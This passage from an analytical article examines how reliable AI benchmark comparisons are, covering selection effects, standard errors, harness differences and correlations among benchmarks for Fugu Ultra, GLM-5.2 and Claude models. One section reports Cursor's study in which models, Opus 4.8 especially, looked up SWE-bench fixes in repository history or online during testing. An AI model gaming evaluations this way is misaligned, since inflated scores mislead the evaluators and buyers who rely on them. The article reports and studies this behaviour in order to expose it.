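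| Correlation between tests | Chance of leading on at least one of 11 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 27% |
| 1 | 10% |

In the last row, the 11 tests are effectively one test. Dependence can also raise the chance of at least one lead above 69%. This happens if a system can be good at one kind of task only by being worse at another, so that a lead on one rules out a lead on the other. The average number of leads is 1.1 in every case, because dependence affects only whether they occur singly or in groups.

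GLM-5.2 led Mythos Preview on one of CAISI's nine benchmarks. If a weaker model had an independent 10% chance of leading on each benchmark, it would lead on at least one of the nine 61% of the time, so this result is unremarkable. Fugu Ultra's record is harder to explain by chance. It beat the higher Claude score on four of eight benchmarks, and under the same assumptions a weaker model would lead on four or more only about 0.5% of the time. Fugu Ultra was evidently close to the Claude models on several of those tests.

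Selection also exaggerates the size of a lead. On GPQA Diamond, the gap between Fugu Ultra and Mythos Preview has a standard error of 2.2 points. With that much error, a system that was truly 2.8 points worse would come out ahead in 10% of comparisons, by an average of about one point. Fugu Ultra's lead was 0.9 points, about the size expected when a weaker system comes out ahead by chance, though this doesn't show that Fugu Ultra is worse.

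Sakana AI's launch material gives a rough idea of how much the choice of tests matters. Seven of the eight benchmarks in its chart also appear in its table of exact scores, and on those seven Fugu Ultra beats the best of its named worker models by an average of 2.4 points. On the four benchmarks that appear only in the table, the average gain is almost zero. There may be an innocent reason for this. The chart was meant to compare Fugu with Mythos Preview and Fable 5, and Sakana AI may not have found Claude scores for the other four. Even so, a reader who saw only the chart would overestimate how much orchestration adds.

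Sakana AI also reprinted four games of blindfold chess, in which the model receives only the moves and must remember the board. Fugu beat each of the three rival models and a chess program limited to expert strength. Sakana AI calls these "selected, illustrative games" and gives no overall win rate, so readers can't tell whether Fugu won four games out of four or four out of forty.

The stock trading experiment has a less obvious version of the problem. Each system traded one anonymised stock, Apple, over 50 weeks of past prices. Fugu Ultra earned 19.4% on average over five runs, while its rivals earned less than 15%. Averaging the runs reduces the effect of chance in the model's decisions, but all five cover the same 50 weeks of the same stock. Sakana AI acknowledges that the result may not carry over to other stocks or periods.

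### Finding the answers during a test

A capable model can look up the answers to some benchmarks. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, studied this on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. Their tasks come from the public history of real projects, so the correct fix may still be in the project's stored history or on the internet.

Cursor removed the history until scoring and blocked network access, except to a list of sites for installing software packages. It then compared each model's score with the one from its standard harness. The results for SWE-bench Multilingual differ greatly between models.

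| Model | Change in score with the answers removed |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Under 1 point |
| Composer 2.5 | 7.5 points |
| Opus 4.8 at maximum effort | 9.1 points |

Opus 4.8 is the newer and stronger of the two Claude models, and it seems to have benefited far more from the leaks. Closing them changed the gap between the models by more than eight points, which is larger than most leads in this field. Running both models in the same harness would not have prevented this, because both had the same access to the leaks and only one made much use of them.

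Blocking the network can also take away legitimate help, such as a library's documentation, so the drop may overstate the cheating. Cursor accepts that the restrictions limit how agents would normally use their tools, which is one reason it prefers tests built from private code. It has developed one such test, CursorBench, so it has some interest in pointing out the weaknesses of public benchmarks.

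The finding is relevant to the SWE-bench Pro scores of both Fugu Ultra and GLM-5.2. In its notes on the run, Sakana AI describes the turn limit and the machines but mentions no ban on looking up fixes, and Z.ai's notes are similar. Anthropic screens its own SWE-bench results for memorised answers, but this would not necessarily catch a model that looks up the fix in the project's history.

Some tests in SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, relied on outdated software libraries and so rejected correct programs. Sakana AI updated the libraries before running Fugu but took the rival scores from Artificial Analysis. Like its LiveCodeBench fix, the update was sensible but may have helped only Fugu. Fugu Ultra still scored slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro on SciCode.

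### One ability or several

The differences described so far come from how people test. Others are surely real, because models can be good at different things. Two careful testers with large enough benchmarks would always find the same order if one general ability determined every score. At the other extreme, if each benchmark measured a separate skill, a model's score on one wouldn't help predict its score on the next.

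Z.ai's launch table has scores for eight models on the same benchmarks, which allows a small check of how the benchmarks correlate. The table below gives the correlations among five benchmarks: three coding benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam without tools, and GPQA Diamond. The Terminal-Bench scores are from the launch table's Terminus-2 row.

| | Terminal-Bench | DeepSWE | Last Exam | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
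| SWE-bench Pro | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Terminal-Bench | | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| DeepSWE | | | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Last Exam | | | | 0.77 |

All ten correlations are positive, with an average of 0.57. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in school pupils. Those who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, and he proposed a general intelligence to explain it. In the table, a single common factor would account for about 66% of the variation in the five scores.

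That leaves a third for everything else, including special skills, harnesses and chance. Some pairs of tests are also less alike than their subjects suggest. Terminal-Bench correlates more closely with an exam of obscure academic questions (0.77) than with SWE-bench Pro, another coding test (0.60). These figures are rough because they come from only eight models, and a different set of models could change them a good deal.

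A common factor may reflect the company's resources rather than an ability of the model. A company with more money can buy more computing power and better training data, and can work on coding, science and mathematics at once. Its scores in all three would then rise together even if the skills were largely unrelated.

The common factor mostly separates strong models from weak ones. It is less useful for ranking the strongest models, because their general levels are close and the remaining third decides the order. Of the three American models in Z.ai's table, Opus 4.8 leads on SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.5 on DeepSWE and Gemini 3.1 Pro on GPQA Diamond. An orchestrator such as Fugu can gain when different models lead on different tests.

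CAISI's results are the best evidence of a real difference in skill, because CAISI ran every model with the same harness and token budget. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 87.1% to 81.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests software repair, but GPT-5.5 won by 78.0% to 60.7% on PortBench, which tests rewriting a program in another language. The gaps are 2.6 and 3.6 times their standard errors, respectively, so chance is unlikely to explain either.

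Opus 4.8 might be better at repairs, or it might have been trained on more of the repairs in SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, unlike PortBench. This pair of tests isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations, but a private repair benchmark would help.

Small tests can also make a model appear to have special skills. Anthropic's June report includes two benchmarks of research-level mathematics. Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview by 71.8% to 68.7% on ArxivMath, but Mythos Preview won by 43% to 34% on RiemannBench. ArxivMath has 71 problems and RiemannBench has 25, and the standard errors of the two gaps are roughly 8 and 14 points. Both gaps are smaller than their standard errors, so they may be due to chance.

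### What can be said for the developers

Developers had good reasons for some of the practices that weaken their comparisons, mainly their limited access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and Fable 5 was offline when Sakana AI published its chart. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* says that no independent evaluations of Mythos 5 were available at release. A rival could copy Anthropic's figures, as Sakana AI did, or leave the models out, as Z.ai did. Copying the figures told readers more, provided they noticed where the figures came from.

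Semgrep had a similar constraint in August, when it could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's security product, where the instructions and grading differed from those used for the other models. Semgrep didn't wait for direct access because security vendors were already using the term "Mythos-class", which it said nobody had defined.

A developer also knows how to get the best from its own model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower in mathematics without Z.ai's prompt, so a tester who gave every model the same plain prompt would have underestimated it. Using the same harness for every model can also help some more than others. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 19 points higher in Terminus-2 than in Codex, while Opus 4.8 scored only about two points higher in Terminus-2 than in Claude Code. Buyers can choose their harness, so they'll want to know how a model does in the best one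 they can get.

Narrow tests are also useful to buyers with one specific job, for whom the better system is the one that wins on the test most like that job. A company that wants to find missing permission checks in its web applications learns more from Semgrep's benchmark than from an average that includes olympiad mathematics. Somebody who needs a single attractive web page can reasonably look at Design Arena first, even though its Elo ratings are a poor guide to other work.

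A narrow test needs to be large to distinguish models with similar scores. GLM-5.2 and Mythos both found around 15% of the flaws in Semgrep's August test, and their published scores differed by 2.1 points. For a two-point difference to be twice its standard error, each model would have to search for roughly 2,500 labelled flaws if the runs were independent, but Semgrep's test had 144. Comparing the models flaw by flaw could reduce the number needed. Developers could let everyone make such comparisons, with little effort, by publishing their results for each task along with the total.

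### The cases side by side

The table lists the comparisons in which Fugu or a GLM model beat a Claude model, followed by two in which a Claude model led by a large margin. Leads and standard errors are in percentage points unless the table gives another unit. In the last column, "yes" means the lead is more than twice its standard error, the usual threshold for ruling out chance.

| Comparison | Who ran it | Equal conditions? | Lead | Standard error | Clear of chance? |
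|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu Ultra over Opus 4.8, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Sakana AI; Harbor for Opus | Same harness, other settings uncertain | 7.5 | 6.1 | No |
| Fugu Ultra over Mythos Preview, GPQA Diamond | Sakana AI; Anthropic for Mythos | No | 0.9 | 2.2 | No |
| Fugu Ultra over Fable 5, LiveCodeBench | Sakana AI; probably Vals AI for Fable | No | 3.4 | 1.2 | Yes, but the software differed |
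| Fugu Ultra over Mythos Preview, CharXiv | Sakana AI; Anthropic for Mythos | No | 0.4 | Not published | No: two testers differed by at least 3.7 on Opus 4.8 |
| Fugu Ultra over both Claude models, CTI-REALM | Sakana AI; source of Claude scores not given | Unknown | Not published | Unknown | Unknown |
| GLM-5.2 over Mythos, share of IDORs found | Semgrep | No | 2.1 | 4.4 | No |
| GLM-5.2 over Mythos Preview, SMT 2025 | CAISI | Yes, with a prompt written by Z.ai | 2.8 | 3.6 | No |
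| GLM-5.2 over Fable 5, web pages | Design Arena's voters | Same contest, perhaps few direct meetings | 10 to 27 Elo points | Not published | Unknown |
| GLM-5.3 over Mythos 5, CyberGym | Z.ai; Mythos score probably from elsewhere | Probably not | 0.7 | 1.3 | No |
| Mythos Preview over Fugu Ultra, Humanity's Last Exam | Anthropic; Sakana AI for Fugu | No | 6.8 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Mythos Preview over GLM-5.2, ExploitBench | CAISI | Yes | 35.8 | 1.4 to 10 | Yes |
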